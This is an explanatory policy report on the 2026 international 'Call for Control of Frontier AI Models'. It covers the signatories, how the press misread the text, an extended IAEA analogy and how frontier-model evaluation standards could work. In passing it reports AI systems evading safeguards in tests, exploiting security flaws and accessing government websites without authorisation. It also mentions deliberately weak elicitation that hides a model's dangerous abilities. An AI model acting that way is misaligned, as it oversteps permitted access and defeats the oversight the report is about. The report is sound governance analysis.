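# The international institution for frontier AI proposed in the September 2026 "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

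## What the September 2026 statement asks for and who signed it

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories are leaders and foreign ministers from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission. They address companies, governments and the member states of the United Nations, and ask the member states to explore creating an international institution for the most capable AI models. The institution does not exist and has no name. The signatories want it to be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

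The Call is about 240 words long and uses 29 of them to request an institution. It omits most other details about the institution, including its legal form, budget, voting rules and powers over a state or company that ignores it. Several news reports attributed more to the 22 signatories than the text they signed contains.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a single trained system that can write text and software, answer questions in most subjects and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. The Call does not define the phrase, so it leaves open which models the proposed institution would deal with. Few companies build these models. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said the research frontier lies with a handful of firms in a handful of countries, according to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*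 (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the broadcaster NRK. Those firms include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their heads had each published a plan for AI regulation by July. The signatories write that AI systems have recently got around the safeguards in tests, exploited security flaws and entered real systems without authorisation, but they name no company or case. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts one episode of this kind, in which OpenAI's agents, meaning models that act on computers with little supervision, accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. OpenAI confirmed this only some days after the Call's launch, so the episode illustrates what the signatories describe but is probably not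 a case they had in mind.

### How the Call came about

Warnings from inside the industry had been building since the summer. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). In early September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent.

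Støre said he was most struck that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, were warning about developments in their own firms. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that the authorities would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. He also said he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response. The interview appeared on 16 September in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

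The idea of a joint appeal came up at about the same time, at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, northern Finland, that was officially about the Arctic. Støre and Stubb agreed there to front it, and a week of phone calls followed, according to the NTB story in Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes, Støre told the Wall Street Journal reporters Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. The aim was to gather as much support as possible for the General Assembly's high-level week, when heads of state and government speak in New York. Støre also spoke to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who he said welcomed the initiative.

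The statement was published about a week after the dinner. That probably explains some of its lack of detail, since 22 offices could hardly have agreed on the constitution of a new international body in that time. There is also no sign that anyone tried to negotiate one.

The two initiators gave somewhat different reasons. Stubb cited the reach of the technology, which he expects to affect politics, the economy, security, science and what it is to be human. In his office's release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), he argued that people should be in charge. He listed three ways to deal with AI (competing, cooperating or withdrawing) and chose cooperation. The Norwegian version of the quotation has slowing development down instead of withdrawing. Støre spoke more of security risks, and said that the most advanced models should develop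 at a pace that lets people keep control of them, which is closer to what the company employees had asked for in July. But the Call itself does not ask for a slowdown or pause, or give the proposed institution the power to impose one.

### What companies and governments should do

A little over half of the Call is preamble. The signatories acknowledge that AI could improve lives and strengthen economies, then turn to its risks, recent incidents, and warnings from scientists and executives. They conclude that industry, governments and society have to act now, provided that stronger oversight does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They also say that AI has to stay under human "direction, oversight and control" and that those who develop and use it have to respect international law. The word "must" occurs four times in the preamble but not in the three numbered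 requests for action that follow.

The signatories first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before a model goes into use and independent evaluation by qualified people who do not work for the developer. These evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd here, because a company can promise to test its models but cannot oblige itself in the way a legislature can oblige it, and the request mentions no law. Perhaps the signatories expect governments to make testing a legal requirement later, or perhaps they mean only that a protocol should leave no discretion about testing. They also do not say who decides whether an evaluator is qualified or how much access is enough, and a developer and an outside tester can easily disagree about both.

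In its second request, the Call asks governments and regional organisations, such as the European Union, to "further develop" and coordinate common standards, which implies that some already exist. It also asks them to strengthen transparency, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents, and to ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation they can trust. This last task responds to the preamble's concern about the gap between countries. Sharing incident reports is the most concrete of these tasks and the closest to the events that prompted the Call, but the request does not define a serious incident, specify who should receive the reports, or require companies to tell their governments about incidents.

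Støre seems to have cared most about these two requests. On launch day he told NTB that the Call really amounted to two things. He said companies have to take responsibility, with internal controls, internal inspection and the ability to stop and to give warning of dangerous developments, and countries have to cooperate on common standards, openness and the reporting of serious incidents. His summary, as Digi.no printed it, leaves out the international institution and includes the ability to stop, which is not in the Call.

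### The request for an institution, word by word

Point 3 is addressed to "UN member states" rather than to the United Nations itself. The signatories ask nothing of the Secretary-General, the General Assembly or the Security Council, and member states can create a body inside or outside the UN. When NTB asked Støre who should take the matter further, he said time would show whether it would happen within the UN or more regionally. He mentioned that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, was working on ideas under French leadership, and that an agreement there would include the United States.

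The member states should "build on existing international mechanisms", and again the signatories name none. A UN timeline includes some candidates: the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which called for global governance of AI in 2023; the Global Digital Compact of 2024; and the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm. An advisory body, a declaration and a scientific panel are very different from an organisation that checks what developers do, so whatever states build on them would have to be mostly new. The vague wording allows governments to sign whether they would rather start from the UN's panel or from the G7.

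The statement asks states only to "explore creating" an institution, which is a weak request. A state that discusses the idea at a few meetings and then decides against it has done what the signatories asked. They set no deadline and appoint nobody to lead the exploration. Stubb went further in the Finnish release from the President of the Republic of Finland, where he encourages member states to take steps towards having international bodies that can set standards, follow their verification and call states together. His version doesn't mention exploring the idea, and it refers to several bodies rather than one.

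The first of the institution's three tasks is to "set standards". A standard is an agreed written requirement or method, for example for how a developer must test a model before release, and it may or may not be legally binding. The Call does not specify which kind the signatories mean, or how the institution's standards would relate to the common standards that the second request assigns to governments and regional organisations. Once established, the institution might take over that work, or only collect the results and publish them together.

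"Enable verification" is the most carefully hedged of the three. Verification means checking whether a company or state does what it has declared or agreed, by means that do not rest on trust alone. The wording does not require the institution to do the checking itself. An institution with its own inspectors would satisfy it, but so would a small office that publishes test methods, negotiates access for national testers and leaves the checking to them. The two would differ enormously in cost and in how much a suspicious government could rely on their findings, but a signatory could defend either as what the Call describes.

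Last, the institution should be able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a defined level of model ability that triggers extra duties or actions. The clause does not specify what crosses the threshold, though presumably it is a developer's model. It also does not specify who would set the thresholds, who would establish that a model had passed one, or what the assembled states could decide. This is the only task that the signatories tie to an event, and to carry it out the institution would need some way of learning promptly that a threshold had been crossed, which the clause does not mention.

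None of the three tasks includes enforcement, which means stopping or penalizing a company or state that breaks a rule. Verification only detects the breach. An institution could perform all three tasks perfectly and still have no way to respond to a developer that refused to cooperate.

### What the press made of it

Press coverage added the idea of enforcement. On 22 September, Pajhwok Afghan News reported in *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) that the countries were exploring a body "to set and enforce standards". Pajhwok credited its account to the broadcaster Al Jazeera, which appears to be the earliest source of the wording. The same day, the news agency AFP reported that leaders had urged "binding safety measures", in a story The Jakarta Post published as *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). This may paraphrase the "mandatory"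 testing in the first request, but "binding" suggests a legal duty. The Call contains no such duty and does not explicitly ask for a law that would create one.

The description of the body as "UN-backed" seems to have first appeared a day later, in the headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It is an easy inference from a statement that came out in the UN's busiest week and addresses UN members, but Støre had expressly declined to draw it.

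Other changes are smaller and easier to miss. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote that the new body would "verify compliance", but the Call asks for an institution that enables checks rather than making them itself. A fact box from NTB, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen included in their report for NRK, misstated the last task by saying that the institution would summon states that cross the limits. In the Call, states meet because AI has reached a certain level, and the text does not suggest that those who attend have done anything wrong.

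The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is also absent from the Call's text. Støre made it himself on launch day, in an NTB interview carried by Digi.no. He said that nuclear technology can produce power but can also be a dangerous weapon, and that the world therefore got the non-proliferation treaty and an agency with routines and control mechanisms. He was answering a question about the chances of success and did not propose copying the agency. Two days later, Zeff and colleagues wrote that the leaders' push echoed the nuclear arms treaties, which is a different comparison because an arms treaty limits what states may have, while an inspectorate checks whether they comply. Zeff and colleagues also reported that Carney had proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms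 and constraints, an idea of his own that the Call does not mention.

All of these departures from the text, including Støre's analogy, lead readers to expect a stronger or more settled body than the statement describes. People who judge the proposal by headlines are therefore likely to think it too ambitious, or to assume it has enforcement powers that nobody has yet offered to give it.

### Who signed

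The list at launch, as the President of the Republic of Finland published it, was as follows.

| Office | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Presidents | Alexander Stubb (Finland), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), William Ruto (Kenya), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Prime ministers and chancellor | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Petteri Orpo (Finland), Anthony Albanese (Australia), Mark Carney (Canada), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Pedro Sánchez (Spain) |
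| Foreign ministers | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates, also deputy prime minister) |
| European Commission | Ursula von der Leyen |

That makes 22 people from 20 countries, because Finland appears twice, through its president and its prime minister, and von der Leyen represents no country. Some reports, including Pajhwok's, added "the European Union" to the 20 countries. This overstates her signature, because she signed as head of the EU's executive, which does not commit the 27 member states. Eight of those states (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain) are on the list through their own leaders, and the other 19 are not. No country from Latin America or South Asia is on the list.

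Published counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission in the version that the Dutch government released on 22 September. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) has the same number in its headline and 22 in its web address. Most of the difference may come from counting the two Finnish signatories as two countries, since the list has 22 names and 21 remain without von der Leyen's. It is also possible that another country joined overnight, because the Call remained open for other leaders to endorse.

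The Finnish list dates from the afternoon of the launch, so it doesn't show who joined afterwards. Neither France nor Austria is on it. France is especially easy to mistake for a signatory because President Emmanuel Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney while Støre was collecting names, and the French government was pressing the Security Council to take up AI and security. But Stanciuc put France among the countries that had not signed by 22 September. The count that a government has confirmed is twenty countries on 21 September.

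The Call is a political statement that binds nobody, and more signatures would not change that. It has no treaty text and no procedure for ratification or complaint. Neither the companies it addresses nor most UN member states signed it. The states whose leaders did sign took on no obligation that another state could hold them to. In the radio discussion that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported, the host asked Micaelsen what such a call changes. The minister conceded that this was a fair question and replied that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had.

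Besides France, Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India as absent. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States saw no need for global controls, while China did not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. Further declarations followed in November, including the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Guterres also appealed that month for safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

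## What the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency implies

Støre compared AI with nuclear technology to explain why he thought international control was possible, but did not discuss how the IAEA works. The agency has long done two of the three tasks in the Call, writing standards and verifying what states do with nuclear material. It has never had to do the third, which is to convene states because a technology has reached a certain level. It also mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an institution for frontier AI would have to start with the countries that already have the most capable models.

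### What states gave and what they got

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957. The IAEA's aims under Article II are to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*).

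The two aims form a bargain. Members may give the agency nuclear material, which it can store and pass on to other members' projects. It also arranges equipment, trains scientists and can help members find funding. Under the Statute, a state that takes such help has to promise not to use it for military purposes and to accept safeguards on the project (declarations, accounting and inspections). A country without a nuclear industry therefore had a practical reason to let inspectors in.

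All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The conference approves the budget, new members and the choice of Director General. A Board of Governors from 35 countries runs the agency between these meetings and makes most of the decisions that affect safeguards. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any region not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority and the budget by a two-thirds majority. These rules guarantee the technical leaders a seat without giving any of them a veto. Similar rules could be useful for an AI institution that has to include the leading AI states and still be able to decide against one of them.

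The IAEA's safety standards are mostly advisory. Under its Statute, they apply to the agency's own operations and to projects that use its help, and elsewhere only if a state asks. In its mission statement, the IAEA describes this work as developing standards and promoting high levels of safety. A national regulator can write the standards into national law, but the agency cannot make it do so.

### Where the duty to accept inspectors comes from

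Joining the IAEA places a state under almost no obligation to accept inspections. The Statute authorises the agency to apply safeguards to its own projects or where the states concerned request them. In the early years, the agency applied them case by case. According to the IAEA's own history, it concluded its first safeguards agreement with Canada in 1959 and carried out its first check in 1962 at a research reactor in Norway.

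The general duty to accept safeguards came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Each of these states must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, and four had not done so in 2024. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) describes the Statute's safeguards clauses as "non-self-executing" because their legal effect depends on whether a specific agreement includes them. Copying the IAEA for AI would therefore require at least two treaties, one to create the agency and another to oblige states to accept its safeguards, plus an agreement with each state.

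China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which each exploded a nuclear device before 1967, do not have this duty. They have voluntarily offered some of their civilian facilities for inspection, and the agency inspects a selection of these. For 2024 it could conclude only that the material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or the states had withdrawn it as their agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items.

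The agency's inspectorate is small for what it covers. In 2023 the safeguards department had 848 staff, about 275 of them inspectors, and a regular budget of €162 million plus €28 million in extra contributions. The department carried out 3,136 field checks and monitored 1,367 facilities and other locations, partly with 1,376 cameras and some 26,000 seals.

### One case from declaration to the Security Council

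North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial report under the agreement, a list of its nuclear material and installations. The IAEA told the Security Council in spring 1993 that the list included a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, where North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990. Inspections began in May 1992, according to a later report by the IAEA (1993).

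The next step was accounting, which the agency compares to a bank audit. Inspectors check a facility's books against the state's reports, then count, weigh and measure the material to confirm that it is there. They also take samples for laboratory analysis. Separating plutonium leaves waste with a related composition, but in North Korea the declared plutonium did not match the plant's liquid waste, which suggested that the country had plutonium it had not declared, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North Korea later called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication" by the agency's staff.

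The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures missing from the initial report. Both looked like stores for nuclear waste, and North Korea had planted trees to disguise them, according to a United Nations account. Waste from the stores could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. When the agency asked to visit, North Korea refused, saying the structures were military installations. In February 1993, Director General Hans Blix demanded a special inspection, a procedure in the safeguards agreement for access beyond routine inspections. North Korea refused that too, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

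According to the IAEA, its Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, less than a year after the initial report, and referred the case to the Security Council, as the Statute requires. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply.

Under the standard agreement, the Board may report a state when inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, so the Board did not have to prove that any plutonium had gone into a bomb. Carlson shows from the negotiating history that the drafters expected conclusive proof to be rare, and he argues that a refusal to cooperate is enough for a finding. A state therefore gains little legally by keeping inspectors out. This rule may be the part of the IAEA's design most worth copying for AI, because inspectors could seldom prove what a developer intended or what a model will do.

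The same rule leaves a lot to the Board's judgement. Carlson counts six states the Board had reported by 2022 (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria). South Korea and Egypt had also failed to make required declarations, and the Board considered their breaches very serious but did not find either state non-compliant. Carlson finds it surprising that "diversion" and "non-compliance" still have no accepted definitions. The vagueness gives the Board flexibility in complicated cases, but also makes it easier for a state to complain that the Board has singled it out.

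### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA bases its routine work on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Iran's stockpile shows how this measure works. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is why *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) says the material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

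IAEA inspectors aim to visit often enough that a state could not divert a significant quantity between two inspections, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). Moore points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often at its members' expense, so a change is politically difficult. The threshold therefore depends partly on what inspections cost, as well as on physics.

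The agency's significant quantity is also a different kind of threshold from the one in the Call. In 2023 the agency had 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards, but the size of that stock was no reason for states to meet, because possessing the material is legal. Inspectors react when material is missing or they can no longer account for it. The Call would have states meet when AI reaches a certain capability, whether or not anybody has broken a rule. The significant quantity shows that states can agree on a number and plan inspections around it, but it is not a model for what should happen when a developer passes a capability threshold.

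### What the inspectors missed and what they could not compel

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969 and had declared its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. The four declared installations there took up just over a quarter of the site, according to an IAEA article on the inspections. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities regularly and reported no significant diversion. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in November 1991 that Iraq had nevertheless got round the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). After the Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq was pursuing an undeclared programme to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation. During one inspection, Iraqi staff removed material after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved, according to a 1991 IAEA report.

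The audit had probably been correct about everything in the books. The IAEA later recalled that the press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but there was little hard information, and national governments held what there was. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplement to safeguards agreements that gives inspectors short-notice access to every building on a site. It also requires a state to report research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The IAEA has since written that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had this authority in 1991.

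The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, and 142 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had it in force by June 2024. An AI institution that inspected only the models and data centres that developers chose to declare would start with roughly the same limits as the IAEA had before the Gulf War.

North Korea exposed a different weakness. Inspectors detected a problem within a year of the country's first declaration, made in 1992, but more than a decade later neither they nor the Security Council had resolved it. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation. From 1994 inspectors were continuously in the country under an agreement between North Korea and the United States, but in January 2003 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration.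 By then North Korea had expelled the inspectors. On 10 January it announced that it was leaving the treaty almost immediately, since in its view only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Iran's case has gone to the Security Council twice, with very different results. In 2006 the Board reported Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when it did not, adopted a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Those sanctions lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned in 2025.

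The second round began on 12 June 2025, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), the Board also said that the agency could not give assurance that the programme was peaceful, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. A year later, the Board passed a resolution regretting that Iran had still not remedied the breach (IAEA, 2026). On 9 September 2026, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 votes in favour, eight abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger against.

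Russia and China could not stop the Board, but they can veto anything the Council might do, so the Arms Control Association considers action unlikely. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Director General Rafael Grossi went to the Council in October to ask for access. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in November inspectors had still not visited the bombed sites and Iran had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged power plant in Bushehr. Iran says the strikes have made safe access impossible, while the United States and three European governments cite Grossi's view that there is no technical obstacle.

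The agency followed the same procedure in 2006 and 2026. The main difference was whether the permanent members of the Security Council agreed with one another, and nothing in the IAEA's design can make up for disagreement among them. The agency can cut off its assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend a member's rights, but these penalties do little harm to a state that can manage without its help.

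### The agency's functions and the Call's three tasks

| What the Call asks of the institution | What the IAEA does | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Writes safety standards that bind its own operations and the projects it assists, and are advice elsewhere | Well, if the signatories mean advisory standards |
| Enable verification | Sends its own inspectors to check states' declarations under binding agreements | The IAEA goes further than the Call requires |
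| Convene states at capability thresholds | Holds regular Board meetings and reports breaches to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | Poorly, because the procedure starts with a breach or lost access and not with a level of technology |
| Nothing | Supplies material, training and technical help | No counterpart |
| Nothing | Cuts off assistance and suspends members' rights | No counterpart |

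Unlike the IAEA, the proposed institution would not be responsible for technical help. The signatories want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but they give that job to governments and regional organisations. A country without frontier developers would have little reason to join an institution that offered only standards and checks. The IAEA's founders put benefits and inspections in the same treaty. States that take up the Call could do the same, for example by giving members access to testing facilities or computing power.

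### How far AI resembles nuclear material

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" is older than the Call. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They described an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict the use of models above a certain level of capability or computing power. Such an authority would be considerably stronger than the IAEA, which cannot forbid a country to run a reactor.

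Mauricio Baker made a more careful case the same year in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker examined how verification had worked under three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation is demanding and includes acceptably priced methods of checking chips that protect secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that states could extend quickly once they had the political will. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the London think tank Chatham House took the opposite position in a 2023 commentary titled *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

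Baker's argument concerns AI development that relies on thousands of highly specialised chips, which are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Nearly every country has some nuclear material, but enriching uranium or separating plutonium is difficult. Similarly, ordinary computer chips are everywhere, but very few factories can make the chips used to train frontier models. An agency could count those chips and track their sale.

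Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than they do from counting plutonium, though. A swipe of dust can show them that somebody has handled highly enriched uranium in a building, but a chip carries no comparable residue from the model it helped to train. The finished model is also a file that a thief or an employee can copy and run on far fewer chips than its training took, whereas nuclear accounting depends on a kilogram of plutonium being in only one place at a time. This is probably the most serious technical objection to the analogy, and it is strongest after training, when there is a model that might leak.

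The sites are a better match. Frontier training takes place in large data centres that use enormous amounts of power and are hard to hide from satellites, and there are far fewer of them than the 1,367 locations under IAEA safeguards. But Tuwaitha was also a large and well-known site, and the problem was the buildings that Iraq had not declared. In a data centre, a forbidden training run could take place on machines that look identical to those around them, so inspectors would need technical means to determine what the chips are doing.

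Nuclear technology has also changed slowly enough for the agency to keep up. The values for uranium that still guide inspections date from the agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980. The number of facilities and other locations under safeguards grew by only 17 per cent between 2010 and the mid-2020s. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency could spend six years on the Additional Protocol. AI companies, by contrast, release new frontier models several times a year, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, so a limit set in chips or calculations would soon be out of date.

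An AI institution would therefore need a way to change its thresholds without amending its treaty. Amending the IAEA's Statute takes a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of all members. The Statute does set a small precedent for a quicker process, since it lets the Board add new materials to the list of fissionable materials on its own authority.

The NPT binds states, while companies build frontier models, but this difference matters less than one might expect because companies also run many nuclear reactors. The IAEA deals with them through their governments, which report on the nuclear material and are responsible for it. The agency's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty. An AI institution could work the same way if governments passed laws requiring developers to give it access. Secrets would be harder to protect,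 because a model and its training method are most of what a developer has to sell, and some inspectors would come from countries with rival firms.

The comparison is weakest on the interests of the strongest powers. The IAEA's Statute could enter into force only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both superpowers could support the system that followed because they kept their weapons, full inspection applied only to others, and they shared an interest in stopping more countries from getting weapons. The Call's signatories are worried about models that the leading companies are building now, so the most important inspections would be in the United States and, increasingly, China. These countries would be the equivalent of the nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA inspects only selected civilian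 facilities.

An institution modelled closely on the IAEA might persuade most of the Call's signatories to declare their data centres and still learn very little about frontier models. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent for inspections among the strongest powers. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it between themselves and sent their own inspectors to each other's missile sites, without involving the IAEA.

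## Setting standards, and the role of national AI safety institutes

A usable standard for frontier AI would have to specify which risks to test for, how to test for them, what access testers get and what a developer must do after a bad result. The Call proposes that the institution set standards but doesn't specify any of these. Companies, governments and public testers have already written much of this content elsewhere. They agree fairly well on how to run a test but much less on what should happen after one. Many of the people who could write the rest work for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, so the institution's share of the work depends largely on them.

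### Turning the request to companies into a standard

The signatories ask companies to test models before deployment and to let qualified outsiders evaluate them. Anyone drafting an international standard would first have to define deployment. If it means public release, a developer can use an untested model inside the company indefinitely. Tests would then come too late to catch systems that get around safeguards during development, which is one of the problems the signatories describe. A stricter standard could require one round of tests before staff start using the model and another before customers do. It would also need to cover updates, because developers change models after release, and to specify which models it applies to. EU law uses the amount of training computation as a rough guide to which models to cover.

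Then the drafters need a list of risks. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice have to assess at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Each of these is too broad to test until the standard describes a specific task. For cyberattacks, the task could be breaking into a simulated company network with ordinary defences and no human help. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide for outside testers, the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to define precisely the ability a test is supposed to measure, which it calls the "measurement construct", before they run anything. It also advises them to explain why the chosen tasks are a fair measure of that ability.

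A standard needs to specify its test method in detail, because small differences in method can change the result. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems, each after showing it eight worked examples. The American institute measured 96.4 per cent correct answers and the Singaporean institute 89.9 per cent. After sharing code and logs, the teams found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2 per cent, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). If a standard had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 90 per cent, the original results would have triggered them in the United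 States but not in Singapore.

On a reading test the gap was larger, and no error explained it. The model scored 73.3 when the British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and 82.7 when the American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. Testers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show what it can do. A developer that tests its own model for a dangerous ability has an interest in a low score, and can get one by not trying very hard. The standard therefore has to set a minimum effort, including the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

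A standard for access could start from AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations used in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). AEF-1 requires at least that evaluators can ask the model any question, and ideally that they can examine its internal workings. They also need computing power for repeated tests, enough time, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results. A standard for testing dangerous abilities should probably also require access to a version of the model without its usual refusals, since a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the ability is missing or hidden. By September 2026, leading companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how to make the results useful.

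Whether an evaluator is "qualified" depends partly on who pays it. Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that can judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers, and that can repeat its tests and continue its work over time. A firm that the developer selects, pays and can replace next year hardly meets that definition. The standard could require developers to pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire evaluators.

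Finally, the standard has to specify what a developer must do in response to each test result. The developer might have to add safeguards and test again, restrict who can use the model, or withhold it from release. Without such a rule, a company could run the mandatory test, publish an alarming score, and release the model without breaking the standard.

### How far the existing texts agree

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through the Hiroshima process that Japan had started that year as the group's president. The code recommends both internal and independent external testing. Since 2025 companies have been able to report on how they apply it by answering a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but the OECD does not test any models.

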